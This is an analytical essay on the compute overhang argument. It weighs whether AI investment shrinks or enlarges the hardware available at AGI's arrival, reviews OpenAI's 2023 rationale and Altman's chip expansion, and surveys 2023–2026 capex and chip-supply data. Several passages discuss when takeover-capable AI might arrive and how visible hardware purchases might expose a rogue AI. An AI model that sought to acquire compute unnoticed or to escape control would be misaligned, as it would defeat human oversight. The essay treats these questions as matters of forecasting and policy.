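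Somebody still has to buy the chips, but a manufacturer that has already paid for a factory has good reason to keep running it and cut prices, because most of its costs would remain if it stopped. The same is true of power plants, which also have other customers.

AI demand may not have led to much new chip-factory construction. In an exchange with another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observed that individual AI companies had been increasing their hardware spending by roughly 3–4x a year, while total chip production had grown much more slowly. AI had mostly taken a larger share of existing factory capacity. He believed AI accounted for about 20% of volume at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, and wrote that it would need more than 100% by 2027 if the trends continued.

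They were discussing whether chip production would expand enormously before anyone built takeover-capable AI, meaning AI that could seize control from humans. Greenblatt set a high bar for "enormously", more than ten times the output TSMC would otherwise have had. He thought takeover-capable AI could arrive before 2030 without that much expansion. In that scenario, each company's hardware spending keeps growing about 3x a year, algorithms improve by another 3–4x a year, and TSMC expands only somewhat faster than before. Near the end, companies merge or buy up older hardware, which gives them a one-time increase of up to about tenfold and keeps the spending trend going for two more years. This increase is room to scale, since the chips already exist and belong to someone else.

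The other person took Greenblatt to mean that progress would soon slow because the industry had nearly used up its hardware overhang, but that takeover-capable AI would still arrive before manufacturers could expand. This person added that faster expansion would bring such AI sooner than expected. Greenblatt replied that if takeover-capable AI took until about 2040 and progress was fairly steady, there would be time to scale up the factories. If AI instead stagnated for years before speeding up, he said, a tenfold expansion would require AI to generate well over $1 trillion of economic value a year. He thought that was unlikely to happen long before takeover-capable AI.

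If Greenblatt is right about the past, the critics' argument applies better to AI chips than to the capacity to make chips. In that case, AI companies did use up slack, as defenders of the overhang argument would expect, but AI's success had led to fewer new factories than the growth of AI spending suggests. Slower AI progress would therefore have left most factories standing and making chips for phones and other products. A later boom could switch many of those production lines to AI chips much faster than new factories could be built.

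### What limits AGI, and what the chips can run

The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production after warning about a compute overhang. Logan Zoellner, commenting on a February 2024 LessWrong post by Lovely, thought the plan made a slow takeoff more likely. He argued that if powerful but pre-AGI systems were already widespread, the first AGI would have a smaller advantage and fewer easy opportunities left to exploit. He suggested that chip factories or nanotechnology could have an overhang too, so advancing all technology would make the world safer.

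Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied with two thought experiments. First, suppose that the next century of technical, economic and intellectual progress happened overnight. Extremely powerful AGI would exist by morning, which is about as fast as a takeoff can be, so speeding everything up can't always make takeoff slower. Then suppose that everyone on Earth hibernated for 20 years and then carried on where they left off. AGI would come 20 years later, and takeoff would be exactly as fast as it would have been without the pause.

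On this view, delay is dangerous only if something keeps growing while the rest waits. Byrnes concluded that anyone who wants a slow takeoff should identify what limits AGI, hold that back, and let everything else advance. Many people who expect AGI to come from current methods think chips are all or much of the limit, so if they want a slow takeoff, building more chips early is what they should most avoid. Zoellner conceded that he might have got carried away with the idea of an "everything overhang", but he still thought that capping training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for a decade or more would make it easy for a rogue actor to build something far more powerful than anyone else had.

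The hibernation case is the most extreme form of the objection from induced investment, with no exogenous growth at all. A real slowdown would resemble it only to the extent that chipmakers, power companies and researchers stopped too. The case also helps to distinguish spending on larger training runs with existing chips, which uses up room to scale, from spending on new factories, which adds to the stock of chips. Most AI booms include both kinds of spending.

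Even if no chips are idle when AGI arrives, larger chip factories can make takeoff much faster because they let AGI's makers add machines more quickly. One commenter supposed that an AGI doing one person's work would need 20 GPUs at $25,000 each. If the world spent $900 billion a year on AI chips, it could then add 1.8 million such workers a year. With $7 trillion of extra investment, the commenter assumed $2.1 trillion of chips a year, bought at cost, which would lower the price of each worker to $120,000 and add 17.5 million workers a year. The commenter arrived at 572 million, which doesn't follow from those figures.

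Another argument in the discussion concerned the type of chip. A participant who worked on AI accelerator chips asked readers to imagine that investors had ignored AI for 20 more years while computing became 256 times cheaper. The $7 trillion build-out would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody would eventually try training a large network on plentiful general-purpose hardware. In the real boom, manufacturers would instead design chips for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. The chips would use low-precision arithmetic and sit in clusters whose connections suited the models then in use. The participant thought such hardware probably couldn't run a much larger or very different kind of AI, and that developers would discover safety problems as they scaled up.

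Byrnes compared this to trying to limit the number of red cars by building a hundred factories for blue ones. The owners of the new chip factories will make whatever is most profitable, which may include less specialised chips. Even if they make only specialised chips, they will take some of that market from older factories, which will make more general-purpose chips instead. Higher volumes will also lower costs for the whole industry.

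He is probably right about supply over several years, since factories can change what they make. But chips specialised for transformers are still very good at training bigger transformers, so specialisation at most makes it harder to run a new kind of algorithm on the existing stock.

### A new algorithm would inherit the chips

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm more like the one in the human brain, not from language models. He expects somebody to discover this algorithm, probably within 5 to 25 years, and thinks it will need remarkably little computing power. He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU, or something like it, will be enough to train and run an AI that matches a person in ability and speed. He also guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant version of the algorithm to superintelligence will take no more than 30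 person-years of research. He expects that by then there will be enough chips "lying around" to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

If Byrnes is right, spending on language models does not use up the overhang. A GPU that serves a chatbot could run the new algorithm the next day, so every chip bought during the boom adds to the hardware available to it. Slower investment would mean fewer copies of the algorithm, but it couldn't remove the overhang, because the world already has vastly more computing power than one gaming GPU.

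The hardware would have to suit the algorithm. Byrnes told a reader that GPUs wouldn't be ideal but would work well enough after some software development, which he expected to happen early. Another reader agreed that someone could adapt the algorithm to GPUs, but thought this might take years if the algorithm's original form was very inefficient.

Buyers also have a reason to want adaptable hardware. The essayist Gwern points out in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* that a company spending $50 billion or more on GPUs, and perhaps as much again on everything around them, will want to make conservative design choices and remove as much risk as possible. Hardware that keeps its value when AI methods change is therefore attractive, and it is also the kind that could most easily run a new algorithm.

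Byrnes's estimate of the computing power needed rests largely on his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, so his own view is in the minority. Greenblatt has argued that even a much better approach would probably appear first in a weaker form, perhaps in combination with language models. It might then join existing trends fairly gradually, giving developers some time to notice it and scale it up before the best version arrived.

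### Which overhang each argument is about

The argument that early investment uses up the overhang is about how much room is left for larger training runs. Christiano's preference for expensive training runs and the case reconstructed by Hadshar and Lintz both depend on developers already being close to the largest run they could manage. The critics' objection is about the total stock of computing power, which determines how many copies of a finished AI the world could run. In the oldest kind of overhang, the hardware for AGI exists before the software, and every chip that could run that software counts, even if it is already in use. Investment in today's AI therefore enlarges this overhang even when it leaves almost no room for larger training runs.

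## OpenAI's 2023 overhang rationale and its later compute expansion

Sam Altman drafted *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's February 2023 statement of how it meant to develop AGI. He wrote that AGI could come soon or late and that takeoff could be slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. An early date seemed to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would leave more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe. Altman didn't define the overhang, quantify it, or discuss whether AI progress would itself attract investment.

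2023 reposts of the statement include the sentence about overhang, but a copy of OpenAI's page stored in June 2026 does not. Nothing confirms that OpenAI removed the sentence. The copy may be incomplete, because it also lacks the footnote text, and the reposts print the sentence alongside the first footnote.

The footnote may explain Altman's reasoning. He considered it lucky that AGI seemed to need huge amounts of computing power, because the world would then know who was working on it. If expensive hardware is a safeguard, waiting weakens it, because chips get cheaper until a small group could build AGI unnoticed.

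Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". It also expected that AGI developers would need to slow down together at critical moments. Together, these statements amount to a plan to move quickly while the stakes are low and slow down near the end.

OpenAI proposed limiting the growth of training runs but not chip production, so the limit could create an overhang of its own. In the earlier example, the room to scale fell from 100x to 11x in three years because the largest run grew 5x a year. If an agreement held that growth to 2x a year and chip production continued as before, the room to scale would instead rise to about 179x. The agreement would work as long as everybody kept it, but the jump after somebody broke it could be very large.

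### What readers took the sentence to mean

One LessWrong reader thought Altman had it backwards, because AI companies in 2023 were spending far less on training than they could have. If AGI came very soon, developers would still be able to spend much more. Suppose AGI takes a $1 billion training run in 2025, when the richest developer could afford $50 billion. That developer could immediately try a run 50 times larger. If AGI instead takes a $50 billion run in 2035, and that is all anyone can afford, nobody could immediately scale up like that.

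Another reader replied that Altman probably meant the basic overhang argument, in which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop after a ten-year delay. The first reader accepted this but found the wording confusing, because a ten-year timeline can describe two very different futures. Researchers could work the whole time and need all ten years, or they could stop for ten years and then build AGI almost at once. Only the second is a clear case of unused hardware accumulating, and Altman's sentence could refer to either because he mentions only how soon AGI arrives.

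The same reader also tried defining the overhang as the gap between the computing power that the first AGI needs and what a more efficient design, found soon afterwards with the AI's help, would need. The reader thought shorter timelines would clearly make this gap smaller. That seems doubtful, because an AGI built before researchers had found the efficient methods would probably waste a lot of computing power and so have more to gain from them.

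Scott Alexander reconstructed OpenAI's reasoning more fully in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, though he said he hadn't asked OpenAI and was guessing. He supposed that people could cope with an AI of IQ 200 but perhaps not with one of IQ 1000, so OpenAI would want to lengthen the time between them. He reasoned that if researchers work hard on AI now, they will find most of the easy improvements in algorithms, and further progress will have to wait for computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion, and people would probably notice a rogue AI ordering a giant computer from Nvidia. If researchers hold back instead, the IQ 200 AI could find the missing improvements itself and reach IQ 1000 without anyone noticing.

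In Alexander's version, the surplus consists mostly of undiscovered algorithms. This version explains the preference for early research and fits Altman's remark that expensive hardware is a piece of luck. But it depends on computing power staying slow and costly to expand, so anyone who relies on it has a reason not to speed up chip production.

Alexander doubted the argument anyway. It requires that hurrying now gains time later, that this time is much more valuable than time now, and that companies and governments behave well when it comes. Alignment researchers had told him that they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. He also pointed out that a company that wanted society to adapt gradually would wait until people had adjusted to one system before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and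 was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

A reader looking for the best defence of OpenAI's sentence pointed to Paul Christiano, who had read a draft of the statement and valued time close to dangerous AI more than time now. Christiano thought the world would probably have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010. But he also thought faster progress had probably gone from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3. Even this defence therefore supports hurrying in the 2010s more than in 2023.

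Other readers suspected that Altman was justifying what he already wanted to do. One noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4 report included a section on delaying the release to avoid accelerating the field, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for short timelines.

### Lovely's criticism of the chip plan

In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for building more AI chips. Garrison Lovely responded the next day with *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, in Obsolete, his newsletter. His argument goes roughly like this:

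1. Altman believes that a slower takeoff is safer.
2. He also believes that a larger compute overhang makes a fast takeoff more likely.
3. The first human-level AI will probably need close to the most computing power anyone can assemble, and improving it will take more.
4. The supply of computing power therefore limits how fast takeoff can go.
5. Trillions of dollars for chips would raise that limit and also bring AGI sooner.
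6. So the chip plan makes the transition to AGI more dangerous by Altman's own reasoning.

Lovely added that cheaper computing power speeds up AI without necessarily increasing understanding. OpenAI had defended its work on powerful models by saying that its best safety research came from them, but more chips don't provide that benefit by themselves.

He predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but argued that even 1% of it, or $70 billion, would nearly double the previous year's spending on semiconductor manufacturing equipment. That implies the industry spent a little over $70 billion in 2023. The trade association SEMI put that year's equipment sales at about $106 billion, so another $70 billion would be an increase of about two-thirds. That is still very large, although investors would presumably spread the money over several years.

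Step 3 is an assumption about what AGI will need. If Steven Byrnes is right that a new algorithm could run on a single gaming GPU, chips don't limit how soon AGI arrives, and Altman's factories would mainly increase the number of copies that could run. More copies would still be a danger, but a different one from the faster scaling that Lovely describes. Step 5 also depends on timing, because chip factories take years to build and can't affect a takeoff that ends before they open. Altman's defenders can object most strongly to step 2, because Lovely treats any increase in the supply of computing power as an increase in the overhang.

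Other critics were blunter. One wrote that nobody can try to increase hardware investment by orders of magnitude while claiming that the risk of an overhang forces them to push ahead. Alexander thought OpenAI seemed genuinely interested in safety, but only as far as safety was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible.

Lovely also noted that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the board members who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, had reviewed drafts of the February statement. He didn't think there was a single decisive reason for the dismissal, but said he would be surprised if the chip plans hadn't increased tensions.

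### Talks, commitments and money spent

The $7 trillion was only under discussion. Firmer plans followed in January 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI also signed very large agreements with cloud companies and chipmakers during 2025. By late that year, its commitments totalled about $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to the blogger Carlos KiK in *Sam Altman Stopped Overseeing AI Safety. He Is Building Datacenters Instead*. Lovely, who put the deals at up to $1.5 trillion, commented that his criticism had "unfortunately for the rest of us, aged quite well".

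OpenAI pays for commitments of this sort over several years and may not end up paying the full amount. The bank Bernstein estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's disclosed agreements would lead to $614 billion of infrastructure spending by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. The largest agreements are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and they typically last five to eight years. An agreement with the cloud company CoreWeave is worth up to $22.4 billion but guarantees no revenue. OpenAI incurs the costs as each data centre comes into service, so delays and cancellations would reduce or postpone them. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these details in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻*.

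OpenAI's spending plans changed several times in 2026. In February it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. Its earlier figure of $1.4 trillion covered eight years, so the shorter period explains part of the difference. In July the projection rose by a quarter, as Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal put the cost at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

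The $856 billion figure is 43% above the February target, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the new figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so some of the increase may come from counting different things. Over the same few months, OpenAI's forecast of the cash it would burn through 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction.

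OpenAI has spent much less than this so far. In 2025 it spent $34 billion on everything, including staff and marketing, against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In December 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed a report that the company would burn another $40 billion in 2027 while tripling its revenue to $105 billion. Adding the $45 billion burn for 2026 to the roughly $36 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected that year suggests total spending of around $80 billion. The $856 billion plan averages $171 billion a year for computing power and infrastructure alone, so most of that spending is still to come, and much of it depends on revenue that OpenAI hasn't earned yet.

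Most of these numbers became public through journalists. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and Altman later said the listing would not come in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

In a memo that Bloomberg obtained, OpenAI put its computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and planned for 30 gigawatts by 2030. That is nearly 16 times as much, or about 1.7x growth a year, not counting any improvement in computation per watt. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, contrasts this with reports that about half of the data centres due to open in the United States face delay or cancellation.

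### Can the expansion be squared with the rationale?

OpenAI may have changed its mind about overhangs. Lovely wrote that if Altman no longer worried about them, it would be great to hear it from him. In the 2023 statement, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated the importance of scaling and had been wrong to think it should release everything. The reasons he and the company later gave for building more capacity include no similar admission about overhangs. The indirect evidence for a change of mind is that Toner and McCauley left the board, and one reader thought the statement owed a lot to members of OpenAI's safety team who had since lost influence. These changes could explain why the company acted differently, but they don't show that Altman stopped believing the argument.

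Another possibility is that Altman used "overhang" in the ordinary sense of unused computing power, in which case building chips and using them immediately would be consistent with wanting less of it. OpenAI's memo partly fits this reading, since the company wrote that "compute is now a product constraint", and a company with too few chips for its customers isn't leaving many idle. But nothing in the 2023 sentence indicates that Altman meant this, and the reading only addresses how much room is left to scale up a training run. Suppose OpenAI uses a fifth of its capacity for its largest training run in both 2025 and 2030. It could enlarge the run fivefold in either year, so the overhang by this measure would be the same. Yet the 2030 run would use 6 gigawatts, about three times the company's entire 2025 capacity, and the whole fleet could run about 16 times as many copies of a given model,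 or more with better chips.

Logan Zoellner, who had defended the chip plan against Byrnes, thought the $7 trillion was largely aspirational and that whatever part of it did happen "was going to happen anyway". If so, Altman's efforts wouldn't have made the overhang much worse. Another commenter extended this argument, saying that AGI will be so profitable once it exists that investors will put trillions into chips regardless, and that spending some of the money beforehand makes the increase more gradual. But building the factories in advance removes a delay that would otherwise slow the takeoff.

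Altman's words don't suggest he thought the chips were coming anyway. In a 2025 blog post about OpenAI's infrastructure plans, he wrote that other countries were building chip factories and power plants much faster than the United States and that he wanted to "help turn that tide". In its memo, OpenAI boasted that its capacity was growing faster than that of its rival Anthropic. Both statements assume that OpenAI's decisions make a difference. They could still be compatible with Zoellner's view if OpenAI mostly takes chips that other companies would have bought, or builds in America what others would have built elsewhere.

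The most directly supported explanation is that commercial reasons outweighed the worry about overhang. In the same blog post, Altman called more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue". The memo similarly presents extra capacity as an advantage over a competitor. The need for capital predated 2025. In a footnote to the 2023 statement, Altman explained that OpenAI had given up its original non-profit structure because scaling had proved critical and a non-profit couldn't raise enough money for it.

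This doesn't prove that the overhang argument was insincere. In early 2023, a company would have trained larger models whether it wanted to sell better ones or use up the overhang, so OpenAI's behaviour couldn't show which reason mattered more. Its later choice to expand chip supply distinguishes the two motives, because the hope of revenue is a reason to expand supply, while worry about a growing stock of hardware is a reason to leave it alone or even slow it down.

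Lovely's charge of inconsistency against OpenAI is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't weaken the overhang argument itself, which someone who had never tried to raise money for chips could also make. Altman's remark about revenue is more damaging to premise 2, the assumption that computing power grows at the same rate whatever AI developers do. OpenAI ordered capacity because it expected to sell what the capacity would produce, and it could raise the money because investors had seen its earlier models succeed. OpenAI itself went on to order much of the hardware that Altman had treated in 2023 as arriving with time.

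## How far investment and chip supply responded after ChatGPT

Premise 2 concerns all the computing power in the world, and OpenAI is only one buyer. This section therefore traces spending after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 through the whole supply chain, from the big technology companies to the chip factories and power plants. Chip sales surged within a year or so, and spending kept climbing. Factories and power supply took longer to expand, and by 2026 they were limiting the rest of the supply chain.

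### Money, chips and electricity

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets. For the big cloud companies, these are now mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $24 billion in 2015 and $94 billion in 2020, according to the chart site Voronoi. Their spending grew about 32% a year over that period, when cloud computing was the main reason to build. They spent $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

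Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* includes Oracle and puts capex for the same quarter at $230 billion, up 118% from a year earlier. That growth rate implies a year-earlier total of about $106 billion for five companies. Fitzgerald's total for that earlier quarter is about $114 billion for only four, so the two totals must use different definitions of capex. Fitzgerald includes equipment that companies acquire through finance leases, which may explain some of the gap.

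Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars* avoids this problem by applying one definition to the filings of all five companies. Their capex has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It reached $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so it must have been about $35 billion a quarter at GPT-4's release. Compared with Voronoi's figure for 2020, that suggests growth of less than 20% a year between 2020 and GPT-4's release, although the definitions don't match exactly.

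Nvidia designs most of the chips that this money buys. Its fiscal year 2023 ended in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Data-centre revenue that year was $15.0 billion, according to Epoch AI, and it rose to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after. In the three months to late October 2026, it was $107.6 billion, about seven times the total for fiscal 2023.

Revenue can rise because chips cost more, so computing power is a better measure of what the money bought. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. By January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. This total includes chips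 that customers have received but not yet switched on.

The same hardware needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses. Cooling and other equipment in the buildings can double that total. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI computing's power use at tens of gigawatts.

### Which trends changed

Some of these quantities were already growing very fast before ChatGPT, so a large increase afterward doesn't necessarily mean the trend changed. The table compares growth rates before and after the release. A dash marks a series that starts too late to show an earlier trend.

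| Measure | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the largest technology companies | 1.3x a year (2015–2020) | 1.7x a year, to over $210 billion in Q3 2026 |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue | – | 3.2x, then 2.4x; most recently 2.1x, to $107.6 billion a quarter |
| AI computing power sold each quarter | – | 6x in 2023, about 2.5x a year since |
| Total AI computing power | – | 3.3x a year since 2022; 2.6x in the year to mid-2026 |
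| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.5x a year | 2.5x a year (to 2025) |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 5x a year | 5x a year |

Capex clearly sped up. Chip sales probably did too, though the short sales history makes this harder to be sure of. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Epoch AI puts growth during the surge at roughly sixfold and links it to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nvidia also had a much better chip, the H100, launched in late 2022, so customers who spent three times as much could get well over three times as much computing power.

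The growth rate of compute used in the largest training runs shows no obvious change after ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that this compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a plausible range of 4x to 6x. That range is consistent with a modest acceleration, but not with one close to the change in capex.

The leading AI supercomputers also kept growing at the same pace. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim studied machines built between 2019 and 2025 and found that performance grew about 2.5x a year. Heffernan explains in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that the number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed about 1.6x each. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a leading machine doubled about every 13 months. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown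 3.3x a year. That might be an acceleration, but the figure covers whole sites over a short period, so it isn't directly comparable with the supercomputer trend.

Total spending accelerated after ChatGPT, while the biggest projects kept growing as before. Those projects could still grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Meanwhile, many more companies wanted large clusters, and companies that sold AI products needed chips to serve their customers. The extra money therefore increased the number of machines much more than the size of the largest one.

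A steady trend can still depend on new investment. If the cost of a leading supercomputer doubles every 13 months, it rises about sixteenfold in 52 months, so the trend continues only if buyers keep finding reasons to spend more. Growth might have slowed in 2023 without the boom, so the boom may have mattered even if the trend did not change.

The total stock of AI compute is growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds average growth of 3.3x a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the stock grew 2.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That is close to the 2.43x in the small compute-stock model used earlier.

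Li's title refers to a different quantity, the number of requests the world's chips could handle at once when running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). This work depends heavily on chip memory and on the speed of data transfer between chips, and Nvidia's recent models improved both. The slowdown in the growth of raw operations, from 3.3x to 2.6x, therefore understates how much more AI the world could run. The estimate is theoretical, however, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that when Epoch tested one recent Nvidia chip with a real model, the chip handled only about half as much as predicted. Epoch also expects the next generation of chips to bring a smaller gain per GPU, about 2.2x, compared with 8x from the upgrade that drove most of this growth.

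### Spare capacity before the boom

Extra money can raise prices or move chips between customers before it adds any chips. Premise 2 fails only if enough of that money adds computing power that AI wouldn't otherwise have had, which depends heavily on how much idle or easily converted capacity existed when ChatGPT came out.

Newman (2026), a software engineer and blogger, argues in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that the AI boom began with a large overhang. He compares the boom to the early World Wide Web, which spread quickly because offices and homes already had computers, modems and telephone lines. By 2022, chip factories were making nearly 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. The factories could easily switch to new designs, and their owners were used to sudden changes in demand. Huge amounts of digital text already existed for training, and most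 office work had moved to computers, where AI could do parts of it.

Newman writes that the world's supply of AI computing power has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. This seems much too high. At Emberson's average rate of 3.3x a year, the increase by May 2026, when Newman published the essay, would have been about 180-fold. Newman's figure may come from a graph of cumulative sales in Epoch's records. These records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other companies, so such a graph starts near zero and greatly exaggerates growth in the first year or two.

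His broader point still holds after the correction. Chipmakers mostly used existing factories to increase AI chip sales in 2023. Sales couldn't have grown sixfold that year if they had needed to build new factories first. This explanation also fits Ryan Greenblatt's observation that AI had taken a larger share of TSMC's output while total output grew much more slowly.

Graphics processors for games aren't a complete substitute, however. A modern AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. It also needs advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor closely so that data can move between them quickly. Most gaming cards use neither. Manufacturers had spare capacity for processors but much less for memory and packaging, which became the limits on AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

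Newman's "overhang" also includes digital text and computerised offices, which made AI easier to train and sell but didn't add any chips. The factories matter most to the argument about delay because they would have existed in 2022 even if nobody had trained a language model. They are the clearest support for treating some computing capacity as exogenous.

### Higher prices and diverted chips

Some of the money became profit for Nvidia. In the quarter to October 2026, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Net income was $65 billion on revenue of $116 billion, so more than half of what customers paid was profit. Competition or a larger supply of chips might have let customers buy the same computing power for much less.

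The computation customers get per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, according to an Epoch estimate that Heffernan cites. Multiplying that by capex growth of about 1.7x a year gives 2.5x, which is also the annual rate at which sales of computing power have grown since 2024. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that AI chips make up a constant share of capex and that the five big buyers are typical. It still suggests that higher spending contributed a little more than half of the growth and better chips contributed the rest.

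The improvement of 49% a year is faster than the long-run rate of about 32% used earlier, but this is weak evidence that chips have started to improve faster, because the two estimates may cover different kinds of chips. If chips have started to improve faster, some of the improvement may come from research that AI sales paid for, as Epoch's GATE model allows.

Memory prices rose much more sharply. According to Alderson, a technology blogger, the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. The AI boom diverted factory capacity to HBM, which uses about three times as much capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. This left less memory for laptops, phones and other products, and raised prices for their buyers.

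The same thing hasn't obviously happened to Nvidia's own graphics business. Revenue from its graphics segment was 62% higher in the October 2026 quarter than a year earlier, although part of the increase could reflect higher prices. Data centres brought in 93% of the company's revenue, so there isn't much left for Nvidia to divert.

Computing power also moves between AI companies and between projects within them. Newman reports that Elon Musk's xAI couldn't use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other work, according to Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*.

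Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to OpenAI, Anthropic and the other top laboratories, so they could still take a much larger share. Their computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have raised money and increased their share. They can't do this for much longer, because once a few laboratories use most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as total chip production does.

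### New capacity and the shortage of 2026

Chip manufacturers have begun to expand, but later and by less than their customers. In January 2026, TSMC said it would spend up to $56 billion that year on new capacity, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in nearly twice that every three months. Some of the gap is reasonable, because chip factories last for many years and Nvidia's customers need new chips all the time. But the gap also helps explain why SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that the big cloud companies would have spent even more if they could have bought the chips.

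According to SemiAnalysis, the main bottleneck since ChatGPT has shifted from chip packaging to electricity for data centres, and then to the supply of memory and the advanced processors that TSMC makes with its N3 process. Each time customers and suppliers relieved one shortage, they ran into another that took longer to fix.

Big buyers have responded by committing to purchases years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and factory capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, and the company said long-term memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase. It expects to take $203 billion worth in its next fiscal year. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. Contracts of this size give suppliers a reason to build factories, but they also let Nvidia and Google reserve output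 that others would have bought.

Production can still jump when preparations are already in place. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that shipments of Google's TPU chips through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful. Customers must have ordered most of these chips well before the quarter began, so the jump is weak evidence of how fast the industry could respond to a new order.

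Whether there was a real shortage in 2026 depends on what one thinks was scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to compare supply and demand directly. For supply, it assumes that the 3.4 million newest Nvidia GPUs in existence at the end of 2025 all run the same large open model. They could then produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) a second, depending on how much text each request contains. For demand, it looks at use, including the number of tokens that Google handles and the number that programmers at large companies consume.

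Supply was growing about 3.4x a year and demand about 10x, but the chips in Epoch's model could still have served all the AI use in the world for short and medium requests, though probably not for the long requests typical of AI agents. The demand figures mix small, cheap models with large ones and hold prices constant. If demand keeps growing three times as fast as supply, prices will rise until some users give up or switch to smaller models.

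In *Compute Shortage, Overbooked Components*, the sceptical blogger kakashiii111 argues that there was no shortage of physical components. According to the blogger, "lots and lots" of GPUs were sitting unused until their data centres were ready, and customers were bidding up the rent on the machines already running. Tunguz records that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described the same problem in October 2025, saying that his company might have chips in stock "that I can't plug in".

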